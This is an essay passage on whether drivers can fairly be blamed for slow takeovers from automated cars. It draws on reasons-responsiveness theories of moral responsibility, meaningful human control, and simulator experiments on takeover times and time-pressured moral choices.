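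NLR gave 40 KLM pilots similar training, and they became better at gathering information after an unexpected event, although they would need to repeat the training for the improvement to last. Drivers have no equivalent except perhaps braking, which they practise every day but seldom at full force. The stall experiment is also a reason not to rely too heavily on drills, since those pilots had rehearsed the manoeuvre within the hour. It is also unclear whether someone who acts so automatically is responding to reasons at all.

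A second pilot can notice what the first has missed. Most of the timings above don't reflect this, because the pilots in the FAA, stall and eight-scenario experiments flew alone. The timings are therefore a better guide to drivers than to airline crews. A second person doesn't always help, though. Beringer and Harris retell the story of a pilot whose aircraft pitched down with the autopilot on. He pulled back, the nose dropped further, and his companion pulled back too "to no avail". They recovered only when the pilot saw the trim wheel turning.

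Altitude gives pilots more time to correct a failure. The pilots in the stall experiment took about 22 seconds to stop descending after their first input, and at a safe height they had that long. The driver on the motorway with a seven-second budget must be braking fully within 5.3 seconds, however skilled she is. But altitude only protects against hitting the ground. Seven of the 13 pilots who failed to recover from runaway trim were climbing at around 2,000 metres, where the danger was excessive speed.

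The runaway trim is the most instructive case for someone deciding whether to blame a pilot. The typical volunteer, a qualified pilot, first acted after about six seconds, and more than half of the volunteers lost the aircraft. An investigator who knew only that a pilot had taken six seconds and crashed might call the response slow, even though it was ordinary for a qualified pilot.

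## What it means for control to respond to reasons

A pilot who takes six seconds to respond may have done no worse than other pilots, but that doesn't show whether he had the kind of control that blame requires. A fast response doesn't show it either, because someone who stamps on the brake when a chime startles them acts within a second but with hardly any control.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential account of control as responsiveness to reasons is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Its central term is *guidance control*, which Fischer explains in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997) using the example of driving a car. He wants to turn right, so he signals and turns the wheel. He has guidance control because he is steering the car. If he could have gone left instead, he also has *regulative control*,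 the power to do otherwise.

Now suppose that a hidden fault would have sent the car right whatever he did with the wheel. He no longer has regulative control, but he still steered the car right for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think that is enough control for him to be responsible for the turn. On their view, being unable to do anything else doesn't automatically excuse him, because responsibility depends on how the action actually came about.

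Fischer and Ravizza say that a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A *mechanism* here is the process that leads to the action, such as weighing up the options. They test the process instead of the person because of cases like Frankfurt's. Black was ready to intervene, so Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, which means Jones himself couldn't respond to reasons. But Black never intervened, and Jones's ordinary deliberation could have led him to act differently if the reasons had been different and Black had not been there.

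The mechanism also has to be the person's own. Fischer (2006) argues in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that people make a mechanism their own by coming to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the results. Most people acquire these beliefs as they grow up. A woman who has driven for years has surely taken responsibility in this way for her ordinary braking. It is less clear that she has done so for responding to a takeover chime with a book in her hand on her first day with a Level 3 car.

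### How responsive the mechanism has to be

In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) describe the two parts of moderate reasons-responsiveness. Both involve imagining other situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person has sufficient reason to do something else.

- *Regular receptivity* means that the person would recognise such reasons in a range of these situations. The range has to form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons have to be moral.
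- *Weak reactivity* means that in at least one of these situations, the person would recognise the reason and do otherwise because of it.

In their example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have seen that $5 million was too much, so she is receptive to reasons to some degree. But if she would not also have seen that $6 million was too much, her grasp of prices is too erratic for her to be responsible for buying the ticket.

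Fischer and Ravizza require reactivity in only one situation because they hold that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many critics reject this claim. The stall experiment gives them some support, since far fewer pilots began by pushing the nose down when surprised than when forewarned. However, the surprised pilots may have failed to recognise the reason to push, rather than recognised it and failed to act.

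### A driver who brakes for a child

A woman is driving by hand at 50 km/h and paying attention. A child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, and she brakes hard. To test whether she had guidance control, we imagine her driving just as attentively but with different reasons for acting.

| Change to the scene | Reason not to brake hard | What she does if she responds to it |
|---|---|---|
| The "child" is a carrier bag | Nobody is in danger | Drives on |
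| A motorcyclist is close behind and the next lane is empty | Braking could injure the motorcyclist | Steers around the child |
| The child has already jumped back | A gentle slowdown is enough | Eases off the accelerator |

She is regularly receptive if she would notice most of these reasons not to brake hard and her mistakes would make sense, such as missing the motorcyclist in heavy rain but not on a clear day. The definition also requires a moral reason, which the motorcyclist provides. She is weakly reactive if, in at least one of these scenes, she would hold back from braking hard because of the reason not to.

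A driver who brakes for a child can pass the test for responding to reasons without thinking the matter through in words. But she fails it if she would have braked just the same for a bag or a shadow, since she then saves the child only by luck. It is harder to say whether a driver with only a few seconds is more like the first driver or the second.

### A driver who does not brake

Drivers who crash after automation fails have often failed to do something, and Fischer and Ravizza have a separate condition for omissions. Clarke (2011) explains in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* that they distinguish *simple* omissions, which are failures to move one's body in a certain way, from *complex* ones, which also depend on what happens in the world as a result.

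If the driver keeps her foot off the brake, that is a simple omission. She has guidance control of it if what her body actually did came from her own mechanism, and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Moderate responsiveness requires that she would recognise a good reason to press the pedal in a suitable range of situations, and would press it for that reason in at least one.

Not saving the child is a complex omission, so it has to meet a further condition: the child would have been safe if the driver had pressed the pedal at the time and nothing else had intervened. A car doing 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second. If the child is 30 metres away, the omission meets this condition, because braking at any point in the next 1.3 seconds would stop the car in time. If the child steps out ten metres ahead, it fails the condition,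 because even instant braking would be too late.

On this account, a driver can control how badly she crashes even when she can't control whether she crashes. With two seconds left, the motorway driver will almost certainly hit the stationary car, but braking would make the impact much slower. If she does nothing, she may be responsible for the force of the collision but not for the fact that it happened.

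Fischer and Ravizza used cases set on a beach to develop the condition for omissions. John sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to bother helping. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He seems responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In one of Fischer's versions there are no sharks, and the child drowns one second after John decides. Fischer reaches the same verdict, so a lack of time can excuse an omission in the same way the sharks do.

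Suppose instead that the water is safe, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help. The monitor never has to do anything, because John decides on his own not to help. John could not have saved this child either, yet Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible, and Clarke agrees. The difference is that the child would have lived if John had swum out.

Swenson, in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, challenges this way of dividing the cases. He links them in a chain, each supposedly no different from the next in any way that matters. Anyone who excuses John because of the sharks must then either find a relevant difference somewhere along the chain or accept that a man who rescues a child, and could not have done otherwise, isn't responsible for the rescue.

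Takeovers are harder to judge when braking would have saved the child but the driver had no time to decide to brake. She meets the second condition, which covers only what would have happened if she had moved her foot. Clarke had earlier proposed that people are responsible for an omission only if they would have succeeded had they intended to act and tried. This proposal has the same gap, because she can meet its condition without having had time to form the intention.

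It is also unclear which mechanism to test when a driver is reading. Clarke points out that people can omit to do things while asleep, when they are not keeping their bodies still in any ordinary sense. The motorway driver is turning a page, and the process behind that is fairly responsive to reasons, since she would put the book down if a chime sounded. She seems to have had guidance control if that process explains why she didn't brake, but if the relevant process is watching the road, it wasn't operating at all.

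### The reason that was actually there

Todd and Tognazzini have a more general objection. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise that yours is. The mechanism he acts on is receptive to nearly every reason, and Fischer and Ravizza don't require it to be receptive to all of them, so he appears to have guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

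Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to count as understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that it hurts her. Todd and Tognazzini consider several changes to the account. The last requires that the person be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

This repair matters when warnings are short. A driver who could not spot the stationary car in the three seconds she had, but would have spotted it in 20, is in a similar position to Tony. She can generally recognise such reasons, but if blame requires that she could have recognised this one, showing that she is a competent driver is not enough.

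### Blame that rests on an earlier choice

If responsibility depends on what someone could respond to at the time, people who made themselves unresponsive are a difficult case. In *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, Agule (2017) describes a man who spends days armed, drinking and taking barbiturates, and then shoots a close friend while delirious. He barely grasps what is happening, so he seems to lack guidance control when he fires, but few people would excuse him.

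Tracing can explain why a lack of control does not always excuse, just as it can for ignorance. The man could still respond to reasons when he began drinking with a gun to hand, and his blame for the killing rests on that choice. Without tracing or some substitute for it, people could escape blame by first making themselves incapable. The Level 2 driver's decision to read can likewise be grounds for blame, but the Level 3 driver's hardly can, because the system allowed reading.

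Some lapses have no obvious earlier choice behind them. Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to act. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, which offers a new version of tracing, starts with cases in which someone leaves a dog in a hot car or forgets a promised errand. People often blame those who do such things, even though they seem to lack both awareness and control.

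Such lapses differ from failing to do something that nobody had reason to think of. In *Agency without Action*, Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024) treat unwitting omissions as failures of rational agency, and contrast them with Joseph Raz's example of not phoning the first person listed in the Munich telephone directory. A Level 2 driver who doesn't notice a stationary car has had a lapse, because watching the road was her job. A Level 3 driver who gets no takeover request and feels nothing unusual is closer to someone who never thought of making that phone call.

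Agule rejects tracing. He argues that people are responsible for something only if they could recognise and act on reasons when they did it, and that we can explain cases like the shooting if we carefully identify the behaviour we are blaming them for. Suppose two Level 2 drivers read for the same ten minutes and one of them hits a stationary car. Under tracing, that driver can be to blame for the crash, while Agule's approach suggests blaming both drivers for reading. Blaming both for reading keeps blame from depending on luck, but it may seem too lenient to the people in the car that was hit.

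### Where a lack of time belongs

Time has no obvious place in Fischer and Ravizza's definition. The definition requires "the same kind of mechanism" to operate in the imagined situations but doesn't specify how narrowly to describe it. If the mechanism is attentive driving, those situations can include some with ten seconds to spare, and almost any competent driver will meet the definition. The same driver may not meet it if the mechanism is deciding within two seconds.

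Partly because of such problems, some philosophers look at the person's capacities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael McKenna (2013) and David Brink and Dana Nelkin (2013) among them. None of them was writing about takeovers, so we can only infer how they would classify a lack of time.

McKenna's version treats responsiveness as a property of the agent. A short warning would then limit which reasons the driver herself could respond to at that moment. With three seconds, she might be able to respond to the stationary car but not to the van in the next lane. McKenna's version avoids the question of which process to test, but it needs another way to handle the case of Jones, who can't respond to reasons as long as Black is standing by.

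Brink and Nelkin argue that to be responsible, a person needs *competence*, the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and circumstances that allow her to use it. Both requirements are part of the principle of *fair opportunity*, under which blame is fair only if the person had the capacities and circumstances needed to avoid the wrong. A driver's competence is the same whether she has two seconds or twenty, so on this view the lack of time is part of her circumstances.

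Philosophers following P. F. Strawson distinguish *excusing* people, who remain responsible adults but aren't to blame this time, from *exempting* them, as we do with young children. A driver who had too little time to take over should probably be excused, and nobody has to claim that something was wrong with her mind. This distinction alone doesn't settle how little time is too little.

### From guidance control to meaningful human control

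Fischer and Ravizza wrote about people acting for themselves. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted that account to people who share control with machines. They called the result *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners feared that having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions would not prevent mistakes or make anyone accountable for them.

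Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain its two conditions:

- *Tracking* requires the system to behave according to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- *Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and also understands their own moral responsibility for it.

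Tracing in this sense differs from tracing blame back to an earlier choice, although both involve looking beyond the moment of the crash. The "system" includes drivers, roads and traffic rules as well as the car, so a person can have some control over it without touching the steering wheel.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply tracking to cars that switch between human and automated driving. They rank people's reasons by how closely each is tied to what the car does. An intention to brake now is *proximal*, a plan to get home safely is more *distal*, and the reasons expressed in traffic laws are more distal still.

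The main example is a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla was driving on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, when its sensors failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The company argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it did respond to his proximal reasons. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that. It did not detect the lorry or the fact that he wasn't going to step in, although it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

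Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule for avoiding such gaps, in which the car follows the driver's most proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog and intends to go straight on. Her car detects a wreck in the lane and swerves around it, because she also has the more distal aim of getting home safely. In a less comfortable example, John tries to drive away from the same wreck, and his car disables the pedals and pulls over so that he has to help. They are not recommending this particular rule, and they accept that people will disagree about whose reasons should take priority.

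Lucy's car never asks her to take over, so the question of whether she has enough time doesn't arise. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control. That may be right about safety, but it doesn't establish whether a driver who did have to take over was to blame. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the theory doesn't cover how much control someone needs to be responsible.

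### Scoring control

Calvert and colleagues (2019) tried to make the tracing condition measurable. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the method, assessors score each person involved on four aspects, using a six-point scale. They take the highest score anyone received for each aspect, then work down the list, at each step keeping the lower of the new score and the previous result. The table shows invented scores for a driver and an engineer, with the points numbered 1 to 6.

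| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding and using the system | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Understanding one's own responsibility | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The final score is 5 out of 6, although the driver barely understands the car and the engineer barely feels responsible for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this mismatch makes accidents more likely. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, so it would be safer to score each person separately. The driver would then get 2 and the engineer 1. The four aspects also don't include the time available, so a driver could get the same scores with two seconds to take over as with twenty.

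Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), compared what drivers report with what simulators record. The behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking in particular interactions between driver and car, but they were not enough to show whether the tracing condition was met. That also requires evidence of how drivers see the situation and their own role. Takeover time is behavioural data, so a three-second response can't show whether the driver understood the car's limits or felt responsible for what it did.

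Suryana offered to defend the proposition that operators keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a Level 3 driver who reads a book, as the system allows, will probably stop feeling responsible well before any takeover request arrives.

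## Can a response made within seconds respond to reasons?

People often excuse a driver who crashes in an emergency without needing a theory to do it. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, describe the usual reasoning: she knew only part of the situation and had a fraction of a second to decide, so we tend not to blame her. A stricter version of this excuse, for a driver taking over from automation, has three steps:

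1. A driver is directly to blame for a failed response only if the process that produced it could have registered the relevant reasons, and acted on them, in the time available.
2. A driver who has been looking away lacks many of those reasons for several seconds.
3. So if she has less time than that, she lacks the control that direct blame requires.

The argument is a reconstruction from separate sources. In *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, Schlosser comes close to the first step. He assumes that people are responsible for doing something, or failing to do it, only if they can at the time respond to the relevant reasons and understand them as reasons. The second step rests on the experiments on how long drivers need to understand traffic, which did not study blame.

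The word "directly" is important, since a Level 2 driver who chose to read could still be to blame because of that choice, however little time she had. The argument therefore matters most for Level 3 drivers, whose cars allowed them to look away.

### Whether the time limit belongs to the mechanism

"Able at the time" can mean having a general ability, or also having a chance to use it. Schlosser gives the example of a driver who forgets to indicate before overtaking on the motorway and causes an accident. She never consciously decided not to indicate, but he thinks she may still be fully responsible, because anyone who can drive can consciously control the indicator as long as the car works. That is a general ability, and drivers normally have plenty of time to use it because they choose when to overtake. A driver with two seconds to take over also has the general ability to brake and steer,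 but she may not have a chance to use it.

Fischer and Ravizza's definition of guidance control is ambiguous in the same way, because it leaves open whether a time limit is part of the mechanism. If it is, we have to test the driver with the same limit in every situation we imagine. If the limit is only part of the circumstances, a competent driver would count as responsive even with a tenth of a second to act.

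A time limit can change how a person thinks, although it seems natural to treat time as a circumstance because a clock isn't part of anyone's mind. A chess player who knows that she has ten seconds left trusts habit and considers fewer moves from the start. If she instead runs out of time while working out a move, she was thinking as she always does until the clock stopped her. A driver who hears a takeover chime doesn't know how long she has, so she may begin by looking around normally and switch to a quicker way of thinking when she sees a car getting closer.

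Some evidence suggests that hurried people decide by a different process. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which people had to answer moral dilemmas either within eight seconds or after thinking for three minutes. In the hardest dilemmas, the hurried group was less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Some psychologists explain such results with two systems, one fast and one slow, but others dispute how to divide them. It's unclear whether a theory built on eight-second decisions applies to a driver who has two seconds.

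If we include time in the mechanism, we have to decide what else to include. The fog, the driver's tiredness and the loudness of the chime also affected her response. If we hold these and everything else fixed, only the actual situation remains, and she failed in it. The same would be true of any failure, so nobody would ever be responsible for one.

A fairer test would hold the time and conditions fixed and change only the reasons. We could still give the driver two seconds, but replace the stationary car with a carrier bag or move the van to the other side. If her response would change appropriately, it responds to those reasons even at that speed. This test doesn't require us to decide whether time is part of the mechanism.

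Whether time counts as part of the mechanism or part of the circumstances still affects what the driver's excuse is. If it is part of the mechanism, she lacks guidance control, as the argument concludes. If it is part of the circumstances, she has guidance control but had no chance to use it, so her excuse must come from something like Brink and Nelkin's principle of fair opportunity. Without such a principle, a theory that treats time as a circumstance has harsh implications. It might imply that the motorway driver with a two-second budget is responsible for not braking fully within 0.3 seconds, because she could have avoided the crash that way.

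It is hard to tell whether someone who didn't respond to a reason could have. Schlosser suggests looking at similar occasions when the reason was more salient. He applies this to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most participants obeyed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks to someone in another room. Most people refuse if they have to inflict the pain in person and can see the suffering. He takes this refusal as evidence that even those who obeyed were responsive to the victim's pain.

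The drivers who hit an object on the Swedish test track might pass this test, because nobody crashed in a later experiment with takeover requests. But the drivers in the later experiment also had more time to prepare. A driver who would notice a van if she had 20 seconds might not notice it in three, so researchers have to test what people can respond to in that little time.

### Fast responses that are not just reflexes

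Skilled people often act too quickly to think, and we still praise and criticise them for it. Schlosser discusses a tennis player who must play automatically to play well. He argues that only her fine adjustments are automatic, because she can still consciously start, influence or abandon her play. He also imagines a sharpshooter who can hit a moving target only if he pulls the trigger without conscious control. The sharpshooter can't consciously choose exactly when he fires, but he can choose whether to begin the movement that ends in the shot, so he seems responsible for the shot.

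The driver with the book differs from both because she doesn't choose the moment and isn't waiting for it. But she may have decided in advance what to do when it comes. Psychologists call a plan to do a certain thing in certain circumstances an *implementation intention*. Schlosser cites a meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, which found that forming such plans has a medium to strong effect on what people do. Suppose the driver resolves before setting off that if a chime sounds, she will look at the road before touching the wheel. If she then does so, her quick response reflects reasons she had time to consider, although she can only plan for situations she foresees.

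Even unplanned responses may be less mindless than they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes a cognitive science model in which spontaneous behaviour comes from rapid decisions based on how well each option serves the person's goals. The entry applies the model to a case devised by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work but starts thinking about a paper he is writing and goes past the shop. Murray and Vargas broadly hold that the processes directing Randy's attention respond to reasons, and that this gives him enough control to be responsible for forgetting.

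The same model can also support an excuse. The processes that direct attention sometimes prioritize the wrong things. If Randy forgot for this reason, he may have acted in ignorance through no fault of his own. Similarly, a driver whose car has handled every situation for months could give too little attention to an obstacle because she has learned to expect the car to handle it.

Reflexes are different from habits. Schlosser notes that the Model Penal Code, an American model for criminal law, classes reflexes as involuntary but allows that habitual movements can be voluntary. A driver who stamps on the brake because a chime made her jump is acting more or less by reflex. But if she brakes out of habit because a car is in her way, her braking responds to a reason, since she would have driven on if the road had been clear.

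One or two seconds may be enough to respond to an obvious hazard. *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik et al., 2020) cites research by Muttart in which 85% of drivers could respond within 1.4 seconds of seeing a hazard that had been hidden, and 95% within 1.7 seconds. If a driver looks up half a second after the chime, she could be braking for an obvious obstacle about two seconds after it. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that she can't respond to any reason in that time.

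However, such a response takes very little into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an influential view that responsibility depends on consciousness because conscious information is widely available in the mind, which lets a person respond to many reasons. On this view, sleepwalkers aren't responsible for their actions because these come from simpler processes with access to much less information. A driver who brakes within two seconds is awake, but she can respond only to what she has seen so far, so she can't allow for a lorry close behind her or a free lane that she hasn't checked.

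### Which reasons a driver has, second by second

The table combines results from the experiments on gaze and awareness, on the assumption that the chime sounds seven seconds before a driver travelling at 100 km/h would hit a stationary car. Each of the last four times is a viewing time from the clip experiments by Lu and colleagues plus half a second for looking up.

| What the driver can take into account | Time after the chime | How it could affect her choice |
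|---|---|---|
| There is a car ahead | 0.5 s | Prepare to brake |
| That car has stopped | 2.4 s | Brake hard or leave the lane |
| What is in a mirror | 3 s | Brake less hard if someone is close behind |
| Which lanes the other cars are in | 3.5 s | Choose a side to steer towards |
| How many cars there are | 7.5 s | Look for a car she has missed |
| Where they are | 12.5 s | Judge whether a gap is big enough |
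| How fast they are going | 3.5 s to over 20 s | Judge whether the gap will last |

The 2.4-second figure assumes that she can tell the car has stopped only from the growth of its image, and that she notices this with 4.6 seconds left. The three seconds for a mirror check is the average time of the first mirror check in Gold and colleagues' experiment. The range of speeds is wide because people judge large differences in speed much sooner than small ones.

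Drivers take longer than the 5.3-second limit for full braking to work out how many other cars there are and exactly where they are. A driver may notice one particular car much sooner, or never notice it. If she doesn't look in a mirror, she won't know what is behind her even after ten seconds.

This suggests that the argument's conclusion is too broad, because a driver can have enough control for one kind of blame but not another. Four seconds after the chime, she could be to blame for doing nothing about the stationary car, but not for failing to allow for a van in her blind spot. Todd and Tognazzini's requirement that people be able to recognise the reason actually present supports this distinction.

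A driver who swerves into the van may still have ignored a reason not to swerve, since she could know that she hadn't checked the lane even without seeing the van. Experienced drivers may avoid unchecked lanes by habit, and when people in one of the clip experiments chose wrongly, they braked unnecessarily far more often than they steered into a blocked lane. But this reason is weaker when time is very short. With two seconds left on the motorway, braking won't prevent the crash, so steering into an unchecked lane could be the best option.

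### Choosing whom to hit

Some experiments on moral choices while driving come close to holding the time fixed and changing only the reasons. Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people drive a car along a suburban road in virtual reality. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and participants had to choose which to hit. The researchers varied the pairs, using 17 obstacles that included objects, animals and people, and sometimes left one lane empty. Participants changed lanes with the arrow keys and couldn't brake. They did nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

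| Result | 4 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Choices that the model predicted correctly | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Lane changes per trial | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The model gives each obstacle a value. Leaving aside any preference for a particular lane, the probability that someone spares one obstacle instead of another is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between their values. With four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicts that people would spare the boy 65.5% of the time. With one second, the range of values was half as wide. If every difference also halved, people who would spare one obstacle 88% of the time with four seconds would spare it 73% of the time with one.

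People therefore chose less consistently when hurried, but their priorities may not have changed. The researchers acknowledge that pressing the wrong key more often might explain the whole effect. A rough calculation suggests that these slips explain most of it. If people made slips at the same rate for every pair and were otherwise as predictable as before, the model would have predicted about 84% of their choices correctly when they had one second. It predicted 81% correctly, so slips would account for about three quarters of the drop. The rest could be chance, especially since the slip rates come from only about 100 trials at each speed.

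Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that people are ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly. But even with one second to decide, their participants usually registered what was in both lanes and chose according to a recognisable set of priorities. Random guesses would have matched the model only half the time. Unlike a driver reading a book, though, the participants were watching the road, knew that a choice was coming and had no traffic behind them.

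A later pair of studies, *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), found that people made much the same choices in virtual reality as when they read about the situation. But Samuel and colleagues report that time pressure in these studies made people less likely to favour young and female pedestrians.

Samuel and colleagues made the task more like a takeover by a distracted driver. Thirty-two people drove a simulator with a full car body at about 72 km/h. Shortly before a pedestrian crossing, the screens went black five times for two seconds each, as if the driver were glancing back and forth at something in the car. Five pedestrians then appeared in the driver's path two seconds ahead, too late for braking to help. The left lane had one pedestrian in it for half of the drivers and was empty for the rest.

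Only 43% of drivers avoided a group of five pedestrians when this meant hitting one pedestrian instead. When the left lane was empty, 10 of the 16 drivers (62.5%) avoided the group, and the other six hit it although they could have steered past everyone. No plausible moral view favours that, so what these six did probably wasn't a considered choice. Drivers who avoided the group and drivers who hit it also didn't differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible, so their stated values seem to have had little influence on what they did.

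The researchers contrast these results with an experiment by Navarrete and colleagues, in which people had four seconds to decide and about 89% saved the larger group. But those people operated a switch in a virtual trolley problem, so the tasks differed in more than the time allowed. The researchers also suggest that stress fixed drivers' attention on the people ahead. The eye-tracking evidence for this is weak, because only glances to the right fell significantly, and only among drivers who faced a pedestrian on each side.

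Watching without driving seems to be easier. *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure* reports an online experiment in which 61 people watched videos of an automated car and could intervene if they thought it should change lanes. They avoided the group of five even though the pedestrians appeared only one to three seconds before impact.

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested whether drivers respond to the situation or follow a habit. Thirty-one students drove a simulator at about 56 km/h with the pedals disabled. A bus and a truck, one behind the other, came into view in the opposite lane four, five or seven seconds ahead. With two seconds left, the one behind pulled out into the student's path. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian, meaning it minimised overall harm, if it spared the bus.

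| Time in view | Spared the bus when the truck pulled out | Spared the bus when the bus pulled out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 65% | 23% |
| 5 s | 84% | 65% |
| 7 s | 90% | 32% |

The students swerved right about twice as often as they swerved left. Swerving right spared the bus when the truck pulled out, but when the bus pulled out, the utilitarian response was to swerve left. Swapping the vehicles changed the reasons for choosing a direction, but many students responded in the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest that swerving right reflects what people have learned about risk, since the danger was in front and to the left. If so, the students responded to where the danger was, but not to how many people might be on the bus.

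More time helped steadily only when the truck pulled out. The effect of time is hard to isolate because the scenarios always came in the same order and the students could have learned from earlier ones. The bus also had no visible passengers, so some students may have seen little reason to spare it.

What people say they would do can also be a poor guide to what they do when they have to act quickly. Wang and colleagues modelled their scenario on a study by Pradhan and colleagues, in which 69% of survey answers were utilitarian but only 44% of people in the simulator acted that way.

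Time pressure doesn't push choices in any one direction. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one of the experiments it covers, people who had five seconds to decide were more willing to sacrifice themselves for a pedestrian than people who had 30. In another, the researchers prompted some participants to feel protective, as a parent would. This made them less likely to hit a child when they had to decide quickly, but made no significant difference when they had longer. Quick choices may therefore reflect what people care about, but may also depend on what people had recently been thinking about.

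### When a careful driver is slow

Even a driver who responds to reasons quickly and reliably will sometimes be too slow. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argues that such errors are a problem for theories that base responsibility on reasons-responsiveness. He calls this the *fallibility paradox*. He imagines someone who repeatedly does a fairly demanding mental task and is deeply committed to doing her best. She is so reliable that she counts as reasons-responsive every time, but because she is human, she will occasionally make a mistake. Reasons-responsiveness theories seem to imply that she is responsible for these mistakes, although she is powerless to prevent them.

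A slow takeover can be a mistake of this kind. Suppose a careful driver's median takeover time is three seconds, and the logarithm of her takeover time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows how often she would act too late for full braking to prevent the motorway crash.

| Time budget | Latest moment for full braking | Chance that she is too late |
|---|---|---|
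| 5 s | 3.3 s | 37% |
| 7 s | 5.3 s | 1.2%, or about 1 in 80 |
| 10 s | 8.3 s | 0.003%, or about 1 in 40,000 |

The standard deviation is invented, and the smaller chances depend heavily on it. With seven seconds of warning, she is reliable, and her occasional late response fits Sripada's description. With five seconds, she is late more than a third of the time, which is too often to call a rare error. The short warning explains her lateness better than any lapse on her part.

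Schlosser observes that people are typically responsible for whether they do a certain type of action, not for its exact timing. A driver who brakes too late has done the right type of action, but in a takeover, half a second can determine whether someone dies. Blaming her for that half-second means blaming her for something she can hardly control.

A reasons-responsiveness theorist could reply that being unable to avoid every error doesn't make any particular error unavoidable. A tennis player is bound to serve some double faults in a season, but she could have got any one of those serves in. This is true, but it doesn't identify anything she should have done differently, and there may be nothing to identify if she was already trying as hard as she does on her good serves.

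They could also say that the driver was not responsive to reasons on the occasion when she was slow, perhaps because a stray thought distracted her. That would excuse the careful driver, but it might also excuse the careless one, because something in the driver's mind helps to explain every slow response.

It seems better to accept that the slow response was her own, but deny that it deserves much blame. She might reasonably apologise to the people she hit, but her delay doesn't show that she cared too little about them. Sripada argues that none of the replies he considers solves the problem. This reply also has a drawback, because it implies that a person can respond to reasons, know what she is doing, get it wrong and still not deserve much blame.

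In practice, an investigator won't know whether a driver who took over too late had been careful. Suppose one driver in ten is careless and has a median takeover time of four seconds, with the same standard deviation. With a seven-second budget, careless drivers would be too late about 14% of the time. But because there are nine times as many careful drivers, about 45% of the drivers who were too late would be careful. To judge a particular driver, the investigator would need to know what the driver did in those seconds, such as whether she finished her page before looking up.

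## How short a warning makes blame unfair

Under the principle of fair opportunity, a driver who acted too late is to blame only if she had a fair chance to act in time. To apply it, we need to know how much time counts as a fair chance. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, quote the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought we should punish people only if they had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" when they acted and a fair opportunity to use them. For a driver with a few seconds to take over, there are at least three ways to decide what we can expect:

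- what the fastest driver could have done
- what nearly all competent drivers could have done
- what this driver could have done in the state the system permitted.

### Whose speed to expect

What the fastest driver can do is a good standard for deciding when to excuse others. If even she could not have braked fully within 0.3 seconds, nobody deserves blame for failing to.

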